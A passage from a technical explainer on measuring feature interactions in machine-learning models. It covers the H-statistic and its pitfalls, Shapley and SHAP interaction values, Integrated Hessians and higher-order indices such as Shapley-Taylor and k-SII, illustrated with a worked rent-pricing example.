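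Pairwise H² can be high even when two features hardly affect the prediction, because its denominator includes only the variation due to those two features. Suppose a model predicts a rent of 650.01 if a flat is central or has a balcony but not both, and 650 otherwise. This is an exclusive-or, like the coin-toss example, so if the features are independent and evenly split, all the variation is interaction and H² is 1. That is the highest possible score for independent features, even though the rents differ by only 0.01. The interaction in the original rent model scores 0.033.

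Strong main effects lower the score in the same way. If a central location added 1,000 to the rent instead of 200, H² would fall from 0.033 to about 0.002, even though a balcony would still add 50 outside the centre and 150 inside it.

A false interaction can have a high H² even when the model fits the data closely. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) considers the function 10x₁ + x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a fitted model that reproduces it except for a small false term, εx₃x₄. The true interaction has an H² of 1/101, while the false one has an H² of 1 for any nonzero ε, however small.

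Such traces are common in fitted models. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, trained boosted trees on simulated data with a known interaction between the first two features. They were surprised to find that H was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated rows. H detected the true interaction but also showed many strong interactions among five features unrelated to the outcome.

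Inglis and colleagues therefore drop the denominator and take the square root of the average squared difference. This gives √(2,500 / 4) = 25 for the rent model, in the same units as the rent, and 0.005 for the tiny exclusive-or. In their simulation, the false interactions among the irrelevant features disappeared. But an analyst can no longer compare models whose outputs have different units.

Gao and Sun tested the effect of the denominator by computing H² with and without it on the same boosted-tree models, using twelve functions with known interactions. On average, the 15 highest-ranked pairs included 48 percent of the true interactions with the normalised version and 88 percent with the unnormalised version. The unnormalised result is close to the 87 percent achieved by a Shapley-based method designed for tree models. Of the false pairs in the normalised top 15, 88 percent consisted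 of two irrelevant features.

They also prove that the two versions rank a given two pairs in opposite orders exactly when the pair with the larger unnormalised interaction has main effects that are larger, relative to its interaction, than the other pair's. In one run, the ten true pairs had the ten largest unnormalised scores, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features whose interaction variance was four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair.

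*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists as a strength that H has no units and so can be compared across features and models. The *hstats* documentation is more cautious, and the simulations support that caution. Scores for one feature against the rest share a denominator, so they can be compared within a model, but each pairwise score has its own denominator. A pairwise H measures how much of the pair's joint effect is interaction, so the pair with the highest H may not have the largest interaction.

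Greenwell and colleagues proposed another measure, based on how much the partial dependence on one feature varies at several fixed values of the other. They treat differences between these amounts as a sign of interaction. In their simulation, the measure ranked the pair that truly interacted first. However, it would give the exclusive-or example a score of zero. In that example, a balcony raises the rent in one location and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the amount of variation is the same in both.

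### Correlated features

H can also be zero for a model that contains an interaction. Suppose half the flats in the data are central and have balconies, and the other half are outside the centre and have none. The rents are 850 and 500, with a mean of 675, so the centred values are ±175. The single partial dependence functions still average over all the combinations, including those that never occur, and are ±125 and ±50 as before. The difference is 175 − 125 − 50 = 0 for a central flat with a balcony and also 0 for the other kind, so H² is 0 even though the formula contains the term 100CB.

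The interaction is +25 for both kinds of flat, so centring removes it. An additive model would predict these flats equally well. But an analyst who concluded that a balcony adds the same amount everywhere would misjudge the model's prediction for the first central flat without a balcony.

Some descriptions, including *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, give H a range from 0 to 1, which holds for independent features. With correlated features, H can exceed 1 because the single-feature partial dependence functions average over combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data, while the sums in H include only rows from the data. Suppose a model predicts 500 for plain flats, 530 for central flats and 530 for flats with a balcony, and the three kinds are equally common. No central flat in the data has a balcony, but the model would predict 740 for one.

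| Flat | Centred rent | Location | Balcony | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −20 | −30 | −30 | +40 |
| Central | +10 | +60 | −30 | −20 |
| Balcony | +10 | −30 | +60 | −20 |

The existing rents barely differ, but the prediction of 740 for a flat that does not exist enters the averages for central flats and for flats with balconies, and inflates both main effects. The squared differences add up to 2,400 and the squared centred rents to only 600, so H² is 4.

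Gao and Sun avoid values above 1 by computing the sums over a grid of all combinations, weighting each combination by how common each of its feature values is on its own. In the example with only two kinds of flat, this would restore the original 0.033. But half the weight would fall on kinds of flat that are missing from the data, so the result would depend even more on how the model behaves for those flats.

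Dropping the denominator does not fix this problem. When Inglis and colleagues made two features in their simulation correlate at about 0.92, the unnormalised score showed a moderate interaction between them, although the true function had none. They attribute this to bias in the partial dependence curves. Random forests can produce some of this bias even without correlation, because they cannot predict values outside the range of the training outcomes and so pull extreme predictions towards the mean.

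Friedman and Popescu tried to keep false interactions out of the model. When their algorithm builds a tree, it gives a bonus to splits on features already used on the same branch, which makes a correlated feature less likely to enter the same rule. They advise setting the bonus as high as possible without losing accuracy. The method works only for models built from trees.

Another option is to replace partial dependence with accumulated local effects (ALE), the method proposed in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. For floor area, the analyst divides the range into short intervals. For the flats in each interval, the analyst computes how much the prediction changes when floor area goes from the lower end to the upper end, then averages the changes. Adding up these averages along the range gives the curve. The analyst changes each flat's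 floor area only slightly from its real value, so the model does not have to predict for impossible flats.

Inglis and colleagues suggest using ALE functions in the unnormalised formula, though they did not test this. *SAILS*, which also uses local effects, remained reliable with correlated features in simulations and correctly classed an irrelevant feature as non-interacting despite its strong correlation with the feature under study. According to the *hstats* documentation, ALE depends on knowing which rows are close together, which is hard to define for several features at once or for categorical features. The presence of a balcony, for example, cannot be divided into short intervals.

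### Computing time and sampling noise

Calculating the partial dependence at one row's values takes a prediction for every row in the data, and the H-statistic's sums use the partial dependence at every row's values. The number of predictions therefore grows with the square of the number of rows, n. *Feature Interaction* gives a worst case of 2n² predictions for a pair of features and 3n² for one feature against all the others. With 10,000 rows, a single pair could need 200 million predictions.

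Most programs therefore use a sample. By default, *hstats* draws 500 rows, so a pair needs at most 500,000 predictions. It first scores each feature against the rest and then computes pairwise scores only for the features with the strongest interactions. Inglis and colleagues used only 20 rows for a random forest with 17 features, and the calculation still took about 79 seconds on a laptop.

Small samples make the estimates unstable, so two runs on the same model can give different scores. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times to see whether the sample is large enough. Repetition shows only how much the sample of rows matters, not whether the model would contain the same interaction if it were retrained on new data.

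### Deciding whether a score is large

The H-statistic has no agreed value above which an interaction counts as strong. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) both list this as a limitation. Zero is not a useful benchmark either, because fitted models often contain small false interactions.

Friedman and Popescu's answer was to estimate what H looks like when there is nothing to find. Their procedure, a form of bootstrap, has four steps for a numerical outcome:

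1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Make an artificial dataset by keeping every row's features, taking the additive model's prediction as the outcome, and adding an error drawn at random, without replacement, from the errors that the additive model made on the real data.
3. Train the full model on the artificial data and compute H.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and compare the original H with the results.

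The artificial outcomes contain no interactions, so any H above zero in the third step comes from chance or the training method. In their examples, Friedman and Popescu plotted H minus its average over ten such runs.

The R package *pre*, which fits rule ensembles, also defaults to ten runs, but its documentation for the function *interact* recommends at least 100 for a more reliable result. The documentation warns that the test's error rates have not been studied in detail.

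An analyst who tests many pairs needs far more than 100 runs. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which is too large to remain significant after a strict correction for 1,225 tests. Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three interactions out of 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 runs, or about five days on their hardware. When they replaced the exact ranks with a normal approximation, the test found all three true interactions in a simulated dataset but returned 74 pairs on average.

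*Interaction Difference Test for Prediction Models* (Welchowski, 2024) provides software for a faster test. The test compares the variance of the model's predictions with the variance of predictions from a version that leaves out the interactions in question and is built from partial dependence functions. It works with any model and needs no retraining, but it tests only whether the given model has an interaction, not whether a newly trained model would also have it.

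Gao and Sun address that second question by training two models of the same type on separate parts of the data. For each pair of features, they remove the main effects from the joint partial dependence in both models and measure how much of the first model's pattern the second reproduces. They also require the pattern to have a minimum strength, because two models can share a negligible pattern.

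They applied this to French motor insurance data. In the first model, the strongest interaction was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78 percent of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth in strength, but the second model reproduced only 3 percent of it, because the two models had learned different regional corrections for new cars from limited data.

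Correlated features are also a problem for this test. In simulations where two irrelevant features were close copies of two interacting ones, the boosted-tree version returned the true pair and two false pairs in 19 of 20 runs. Both models had used the copies to fit part of the true interaction, so replication could not reveal the error.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) ranks a pair of features by how much adding it to an additive model improves predictions on new data. H² instead measures the interactions a finished model contains, whether or not they improve its predictions.

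### Strength without direction or shape

H is computed from squared values, so it does not show whether two features reinforce or weaken each other. If a second landlord charges 500 + 300C + 150B − 100CB, a balcony adds 150 outside the centre and 50 inside it, the reverse of the original model. The main effects are still ±125 and ±50, and the interaction is still 25 in size, so H² is 0.033 for both landlords.

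The H-statistic also doesn't show where an interaction occurs. *VINE* (2019) notes that such scores describe an average over the data and don't identify the regions where the interaction is strong or weak. A moderate score could come from a slight interaction across all flats or a large one in a few.

The usual advice is to use H to choose pairs of features and then plot their joint partial dependence. In the Miami model, the plots for distance to the ocean and house age show that age matters less the closer a house is to the ocean. In a model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues found a moderate H for the number of sexual partners and the number of past sexually transmitted diseases, but the plotted surface was flat, so there was little to explain.

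### Reading "H = 0.18"

Someone summarizing the rent model might write that location and balcony interact with H = 0.18. The misreadings described here are inferred from the formula, not observed in tests with readers.

H is the square root of a share of variance. Here H is 0.18, and the interaction accounts for 3.3 percent of the variance in the two features' joint partial dependence. A lay reader would probably take the 0.18 to mean instead that 18 percent of the rent itself comes from the interaction. Once floor area enters the model as above, the interaction accounts for only about 0.6 percent of the variance in all rents, although H for the pair is still 0.18.

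Readers who know some statistics might mistake H for a correlation between location and balconies, or for the probability that the interaction is real. The features in this example are independent, and H doesn't measure how certain the interaction is.

Others may decide that 0.18 is too low to matter, although a balcony is worth three times as much in the centre as outside it. A tenant choosing between two flats needs the amounts, 50 and 150, which nobody can work out from H.

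## Shapley interaction values for a pair of features

Unlike the H-statistic, Shapley interaction values explain one prediction at a time, in the units of the output. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together might divide what they earn. For a model, the features are the players, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and a reference.

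### The value function and the Shapley value

To divide the earnings, we need to know what each group of players would earn without the others. For a model, the counterpart of a group's earnings is the value function v, which gives the model's expected output when only a chosen set of features is known. The model's predicted price for the central flat with a balcony is 850. We again assume that half the flats are central, half have balconies, and the two features are independent.

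| Known features | Flats in the average | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four kinds | 650 |
| Location | Central flats, with and without a balcony | 775 |
| Balcony | Flats with a balcony, in both locations | 700 |
| Both | This kind of flat only | 850 |

The rent is 200 above the mean, and the Shapley value splits this 200 between location and balcony by averaging what each adds over the two possible orders. Location adds 775 − 650 = 125 if it comes first and 850 − 700 = 150 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 137.5. The balcony adds 50 if it comes first and 75 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 62.5.

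*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the general formula. For feature i in a model with n features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

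### The interaction of a pair

A balcony adds 50 when the location is unknown and 75 when it is known. The difference, 25, is the interaction. In general, for features i and j and a set S of other features, the second-order difference is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For the flat, S is empty and the calculation is 850 − 775 − 700 + 650 = 25. This matches the interaction from the functional ANOVA, because both use the same averages. For a central flat without a balcony, the interaction value is −25.

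When a model has more features, the difference can change with what else is known. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, therefore describe a pair's interaction as a weighted average of the differences over all sets of other features. The pairwise Shapley interaction index (SII) is

SIIᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

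The same weights come from choosing the size of S uniformly at random from 0 to n − 2, then choosing a set of that size uniformly at random. With two features, S can only be the empty set, so the index is 25.

Fujimoto and colleagues trace the pairwise index to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and note that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it to larger groups of players.

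### The SHAP matrix and its halved interactions

The two Shapley values already add up to the full 200, so adding the index of 25 would count the interaction twice. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) solved this problem in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with SHAP interaction values. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is their name for Shapley values that explain a model's predictions, and also the name of a widely used software package.

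SHAP interaction values form a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. Half of each pair's interaction goes in the cell for i and j, and the other half in the cell for j and i. The diagonal cell is the feature's Shapley value minus the other cells in its row. For the flat, the matrix is

| | Location | Balcony |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 125 | 12.5 |
| Balcony | 12.5 | 50 |

The location row adds up to 137.5 and the balcony row to 62.5, which are their Shapley values. All four cells add up to 200. The diagonal holds the main effects, and the interaction of 25 is split equally between the other two cells, 12.5 in each.

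The halving is easy to miss because it appears in the published formula only as a 2 in the denominator. A user who looks up location and balcony in the matrix finds 12.5 and may report an interaction half its real size. A notebook in the SHAP documentation shows the same halving with a model that contains the term 2x₁x₂. In the first row of the data, both features are about 0.5, so the term contributes 0.5 to the prediction, and the matrix shows 0.25 twice.

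The plotting function *sv_interaction*, from the R package shapviz, doubles the off-diagonal values, so a plot of the flat's interaction would show 25 where the raw matrix has 12.5. A test file for the boosted-tree package XGBoost, *test interactions*, checks that the matrix is symmetric and that its rows add up to the features' contributions. Anyone who compares interactions across programs, or compares an interaction with a main effect, first has to check whether the number is the full interaction or half of it.

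### Changing the reference

The matrix explains why the flat costs more than the average flat, but a tenant may prefer to know why it costs more than a plain flat outside the centre. For that comparison, the value function consists of the four rents themselves, 500, 700, 550 and 850. This gives the original formula again, with main effects of 200 and 50 and an interaction of 100. The new matrix has 200 and 50 on its diagonal and 50 in each of the other cells, and its rows add up to the Shapley values of 250 and 100 from the earlier example. The interaction is now four times as large, although the flat and the model are the same.

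Any kind of flat can serve as the reference:

| Reference flat | Location | Balcony | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the centre, no balcony | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Outside the centre, balcony | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Central, no balcony | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Central, balcony | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 125 | 50 | 25 |

The zeros appear because a feature that the flat shares with the reference cannot contribute to the difference between them. The last row is the original explanation. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, when absent features are replaced without regard to the known ones, Shapley values computed against a whole dataset are the average of those computed against each of its rows. The same holds for interactions, since they are sums and differences of the same quantities. The interaction of 25 is therefore the average of 100 from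 one comparison and 0 from each of the other three.

A single reference, often called a baseline, is easy to understand but can be hard to choose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common choice of setting every feature to zero, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. A baseline of average values is odd in a different way, because a person of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both features, however much the model relies on them.

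*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three value functions. The single-reference version uses one baseline, the marginal version uses the interventional averages described earlier, and the conditional version uses the observational ones. The marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

For interactions, the disagreement can extend to the sign. Suppose, as in the earlier example of correlated flats, that 80 percent of central flats have a balcony and 20 percent of the others do. The mean rent is now 665. The two value functions for the central flat with a balcony are

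| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | 665 |
| Location | 775 | 820 |
| Balcony | 700 | 790 |
| Both | 850 | 850 |
| Interaction | +40 | −95 |

In the conditional version, learning that a flat is central already suggests that it has a balcony, so learning about the balcony afterwards adds only 30, compared with 125 if the balcony comes first. The difference of −95 mixes the landlord's bonus for central balconies with the overlap in information between the two features. The +40 is the better figure for a reader who wants to know how the model combines its inputs.

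Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in explanations of this kind, and they ask researchers to report it. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) likewise treat the baseline and the way of hiding features as modelling decisions that define the game.

### When the diagonal is not a main effect

The diagonal contains exactly the main effects when there are two features, but it may not when there are three or more. Suppose the extra 100 for a central balcony applies only on high floors, so the rent is 500 + 200C + 50B + 100CBF, where F is 1 on a high floor. We compare a central, high-floor flat that has a balcony with a low-floor flat outside the centre without one.

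For location and balcony, the second-order difference is 0 if the floor is absent and 100 if it is present. The index averages these to 50, and the other two pairs also get 50 each. The pairs therefore total 150, although the interaction in the model adds only 100. The Shapley values include a third of that 100 for each feature. The matrix then subtracts half of each of the feature's two pair values, 50 in all, which leaves 183.3 for location, 33.3 for the balcony and −16.7 for the floor on the diagonal. All the cells still add up to the difference of 350.

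A reader would conclude that a high floor lowers the rent on its own, when it has no effect by itself. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) described the diagonal as main effects. In the version published in 2020, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, they called it "the remaining effects", which is more accurate for models like this one. Indices designed for larger groups treat the three-way term separately.

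### What the axioms guarantee

Supporters of Shapley methods often argue that no other methods have certain desirable properties, known as axioms. For single features, Lundberg and colleagues list three, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The scores must add up to the prediction. A feature that never changes the value function must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score must not fall.

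Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, did something similar for interactions. They started from three axioms:

- Linearity: if one model is the sum of two others, its interactions are the sums of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that always adds the same amount, whatever else is known, has no interaction with any other feature.
- Symmetry: renaming or reordering the features does not change the result.

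These conditions do not determine the weights in the average. The Banzhaf interaction index, for example, also meets them but gives every set of other features the same weight. With four features, the empty set has a weight of one quarter in the Banzhaf index and one third in the SII. Roubens and Grabisch therefore added a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, as *Technical Note* (2020) puts it, the interaction of a group equals the interaction of the group without one member when that member is present, minus the same quantity when the member is absent. For balcony and location, the interaction is the balcony's Shapley value when location is known, 75, minus its Shapley value when location is unknown, 50.

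Fujimoto and colleagues consider this axiom technical and "tailor-made". They derive the same index from conditions about partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members contribute nothing until all are present, so it behaves like a single player.

Once the value function is fixed, the axioms determine a single interaction value. For 650, 775, 700 and 850, it is 25. But the axioms apply equally well to 500, 700, 550 and 850, and are not a basis for preferring one set of numbers to the other. The analyst still has to choose the reference, the treatment of correlated features and the output scale, such as log-odds or probabilities, since the axioms hold equally well for both.

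### Exact values for tree ensembles

The formulas use every set of features, and a model with 30 features has more than a billion sets, so for most models, programs can only estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets. Trees are an exception because each path from the top of a tree to a leaf (a final prediction) tests only a few features, and no other feature can affect whether a case reaches that leaf.

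The expected output for any set of known features can be calculated from the tree. The calculation follows the case's own branch at each split on a known feature, and follows both branches at each split on an unknown one, weighting them by the share of training cases that went each way. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm, Tree SHAP, does this for all sets at once. As it moves down the tree, it records what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch, which is all the information required for the Shapley formula. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the results for hundreds or thousands of trees.

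This makes the computation time grow with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. In the 2018 paper, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

The algorithm uses the recursive property to compute the interactions. For each feature j, it runs once with j present and once with j absent, and the cell for i and j is half the difference between the two Shapley values of feature i. Each feature needs its own two runs, so the running time grows with the number of features. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) removes that dependence by considering only features on the same path, and runs the calculation on graphics processors.

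Later methods include *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), which handles groups of any size, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), which writes the index in another form. In that form, each of the other features is present independently with probability p, and the index is the expected second-order difference averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1.

Speed matters most when an analyst wants interactions for a whole dataset. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed more than three years of processor time to compute reliable interaction values for their chronic kidney disease data, which had 333 features and 10,745 patient visits.

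They also explained a model of mortality trained on 14,407 people. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted log hazard of death by 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the person. Interaction values showed that age accounted for most of this spread, since high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. The model always predicted a higher risk for men than for women, and the interaction values for age and sex showed that the gap was widest at about 60.

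"Exact" here means exact for a particular value function. The published version of the method can average over a background dataset supplied by the user or use the shares of training cases stored in the tree. With correlated features, the second option's results can depend on how the tree is built. Suppose two trees reproduce the four rents perfectly, but one splits first on location and the other first on balcony. With the correlated flats above, the first tree gives the central flat with a balcony an interaction of −5 and the second gives it −50, while a marginal average over the same flats gives +40. An analyst can avoid this dependence on the order of splits by supplying background data, where the software allows it.

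### Integrated Hessians for neural networks

For neural networks, explanation methods can usually use slopes instead of tree leaves. A slope measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. Integrated Gradients, a standard method for scoring single features, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. It averages each feature's slope along this line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

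Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply this method to its own output, to measure how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features, the value is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ [∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

where x′ is the baseline and the second derivative is taken at the point x′ + αβ(x − x′). As in the SHAP matrix, the cells are symmetric and add up to the difference from the baseline, and the diagonal is what remains of each feature's score after subtracting its interactions.

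In one example, a network computes an exclusive-or of two inputs. With both inputs off as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores whether both are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians shows a negative interaction when both are on, because either input alone would raise the output, but turning on both cancels the increase. In another, a language model correctly rates "this movie was not bad" as positive, and Integrated Hessians finds a positive interaction between "not" and "bad".

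Many networks use a function called ReLU that makes them piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the explanation, and the network does not need to be retrained.

They tested the method on simulated data with ten features and twenty pairwise interactions. In the results they chart, it identified the largest interactions sooner than three of the four alternatives, all but a sampled version of the SII. But sampling was much slower, and they estimated that it would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 cases with 500 features each.

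The two methods divide effects differently even for the rent model. If location and balcony can vary continuously between 0 and 1 and the baseline is a plain flat outside the centre, the matrices are as follows:

| | Location diagonal | Balcony diagonal | Each off-diagonal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Hessians | 225 | 75 | 25 |

Both add up to 350, but Integrated Hessians puts half of the 100 for central balconies on the diagonal. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the general rule that half of a product of two features goes to the pair and a quarter to each feature's main effect. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) explain in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that the method varies both features together and so cannot separate what each does alone. A reader who takes the diagonal as the main effect would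 think a balcony outside the centre adds 75, when it adds 50. *Distributing Synergy Functions* proposes a corrected version that first assigns one-feature and two-feature terms to their own cells.

### Is an equal split a fact about the model?

The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, giving location and balcony 12.5 each. Critics can fairly object that nothing in the model supports this division. The landlord's formula adds 100 when a flat is central and has a balcony, but does not divide the 100 between the two features. A tenant who already lives in the centre and is considering a balcony has reason to credit the whole interaction to the balcony, while someone who insists on a balcony and is choosing a location has reason to credit it all to the location.

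Other methods divide interactions unequally. Baniecki and colleagues compare several on the function x₁ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value splits the joint term equally between the two features. Integrated Gradients gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, because x₂ is squared. Each set of scores adds up to the prediction, so that requirement can't be used to choose between the methods.

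One defence of equal shares is that people find them natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people, recruited online without regard to expertise in machine learning, a small decision tree in which a disease risk was high only if a patient had both fever and cough. Participants divided a 60-point rise in risk, from an average of 20 to 80, between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. In a later study, 33 people assigned blame for a "sickness score" in twelve cases, and their consensus matched the Shapley values in all twelve.

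In all these models, however, fever and cough played the same role, so we can learn little from the results about how people would divide an interaction like x₁x₂². The participants also assigned credit themselves, and neither study tested whether people could read a matrix of interaction values.

The better defence is that the matrix shows the reader what was split. For the flat, it shows 125, 50 and two cells of 12.5, so a reader who rejects the equal division can add the two cells and divide the 25 differently. Baniecki and colleagues propose a matrix that can also show unequal divisions. It measures how much each feature changes another feature's score while the other feature stays present, so the two cells for a pair may differ. For x₁ + x₁x₂² and Integrated Gradients, it keeps the interaction's shares of one third and two thirds, and the diagonal contains only the x₁ term.

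Leaving the interaction unsplit may be simpler for a lay reader. An explanation could list 125 for location, 50 for the balcony and 25 for having both, along with the kind of flat used for comparison.

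## Interactions among three or more features

A model with 20 features can have 190 two-way interactions, 1,140 three-way interactions and 4,845 four-way interactions, and about a million across groups of every size. Few readers could use a list that long, so analysts choose a highest order and report nothing above it. Effects above that order still contribute to the prediction. For the reported numbers to add up to the prediction, an index has to assign those effects to lower-order terms, and the main indices do this in different ways.

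### The complete decomposition

Any value function splits exactly into one number for every group of features. Game theorists call these numbers Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends. A group's coefficient is its value minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it, including the empty group. The direct formula is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, from the empty set to S itself. For a pair, this is the second-order difference when no other feature is known. Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of S gives back v(S).

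This example uses the earlier rent model in which the extra 100 for a central balcony applies only on high floors. The reference is again a low-floor flat outside the centre without a balcony.

| Known features | v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| Location | 700 | 200 |
| Balcony | 550 | 50 |
| Floor | 500 | 0 |
| Location and balcony | 750 | 0 |
| Location and floor | 700 | 0 |
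| Balcony and floor | 550 | 0 |
| All three | 850 | 100 |

The coefficients match the landlord's formula, but the SHAP matrix for the same flat has three pairwise interactions of 50 and a main effect of −16.7 for the floor.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Möbius coefficients also split the model itself into a sum of terms if a group's value depends only on the features in the group. When the features are independent and the value function averages over those outside the group, the terms are those of the functional ANOVA. Conversely, every way of writing a model as a sum of terms corresponds to some value function, so choosing a value function amounts to choosing a decomposition.

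Even a simple rule can have a very long complete decomposition, so high-order coefficients do not always mean that a model is complicated. Suppose a landlord adds 100 to the rent if a flat has at least one of three amenities. Each amenity then has a coefficient of 100, each pair has −100 to avoid counting the bonus twice, and the triple has +100. With 20 amenities, the same rule has more than a million nonzero coefficients.

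### A three-way interaction explained to order two

The bonus for a central, high-floor balcony, divided by 100, is a game with three features that is worth 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the one for the triple, which is 1.

An explanation of order two has three main effects and three pairwise values, but no place for the triple. The features play identical roles, so all the main effects should equal some number a and all the pairwise values some number b. For the total to be right, 3a + 3b must equal 1. Many choices of a and b satisfy this, and the three best-known indices do not all choose the same one:

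| Index | Each main effect | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| k-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

### Shapley-Taylor

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) assigns all effects above the cut-off to the highest order of the explanation. In an explanation of order two, a feature's main effect is what it adds to the reference on its own. In the game, one feature alone adds nothing, so each main effect is 0.

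For a pair, the method puts all the features in a random order and computes the second-order difference, treating the features that come before both members as known. In the game, this difference is 1 if the third feature comes first and 0 otherwise. The third feature comes first in a third of all orders, so each pair gets 1/3.

Five axioms uniquely determine the Shapley-Taylor interaction index. Three of them, linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom, are shared with the pairwise Shapley interaction index. The efficiency axiom requires the main effects and interactions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. The interaction distribution axiom covers games in which a group has an effect only when all its members are present. It assigns zero to smaller groups inside that group if they are below the highest order of the explanation. The name comes from the Taylor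 series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point and leaves the rest to a remainder. The index's lower orders correspond to the derivatives and its highest order to the remainder.

Dhamdhere and colleagues support their index, Shapley-Taylor, with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 0 or 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature a main effect of 1, as one would expect, and gives each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, a total of 3c/2 for an interaction that contributes only c. If c is large enough, this makes the diagonal of the SHAP matrix negative, as it was for the floor in the rent model.

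### k-SII, or n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg instead build on the Shapley values that people already use. They call their method n-Shapley values, and it is also known as k-SII, where n or k is the highest order. It starts from the ordinary Shapley values and adds Shapley interaction indices one order at a time. At each step, it corrects the lower-order values so that the total stays the same:

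new value for S = old value for S + B × (sum of the indices of the new order for groups that contain S)

B is a Bernoulli number, from a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. Its value depends on how much the new order exceeds the size of S. It is −1/2 for a difference of one and 1/6 for a difference of two.

In the game, each Shapley value is 1/3 and each pairwise index is 1/2, the same fractions as for the 100 that a high-floor balcony added in the rent example. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so its main effect is 1/3 − 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. At order two, k-SII equals the SHAP interaction values, which is why the floor got −16.7 in the rent example.

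Raising the order to three corrects the explanation. The index for the triple is 1, so each pair changes to 1/2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0 and each main effect to −1/6 + 1/6 × 1 = 0. Only the triple's value of 1 remains. Raising the order can also be used to check for missed interactions. If the lower-order values change, the model has interactions above the old cut-off. If they don't change, such interactions may still exist but cancel out.

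The highest-order values in k-SII are Shapley interaction indices, so they are based on the recursive axiom described earlier. The Bernoulli corrections make the values efficient, which the uncorrected indices are not. Without the corrections, the Shapley values in the game add up to 1 and the pairwise indices to 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The drawback is that a feature that does nothing by itself can have a negative main effect.

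### Faith-Shap

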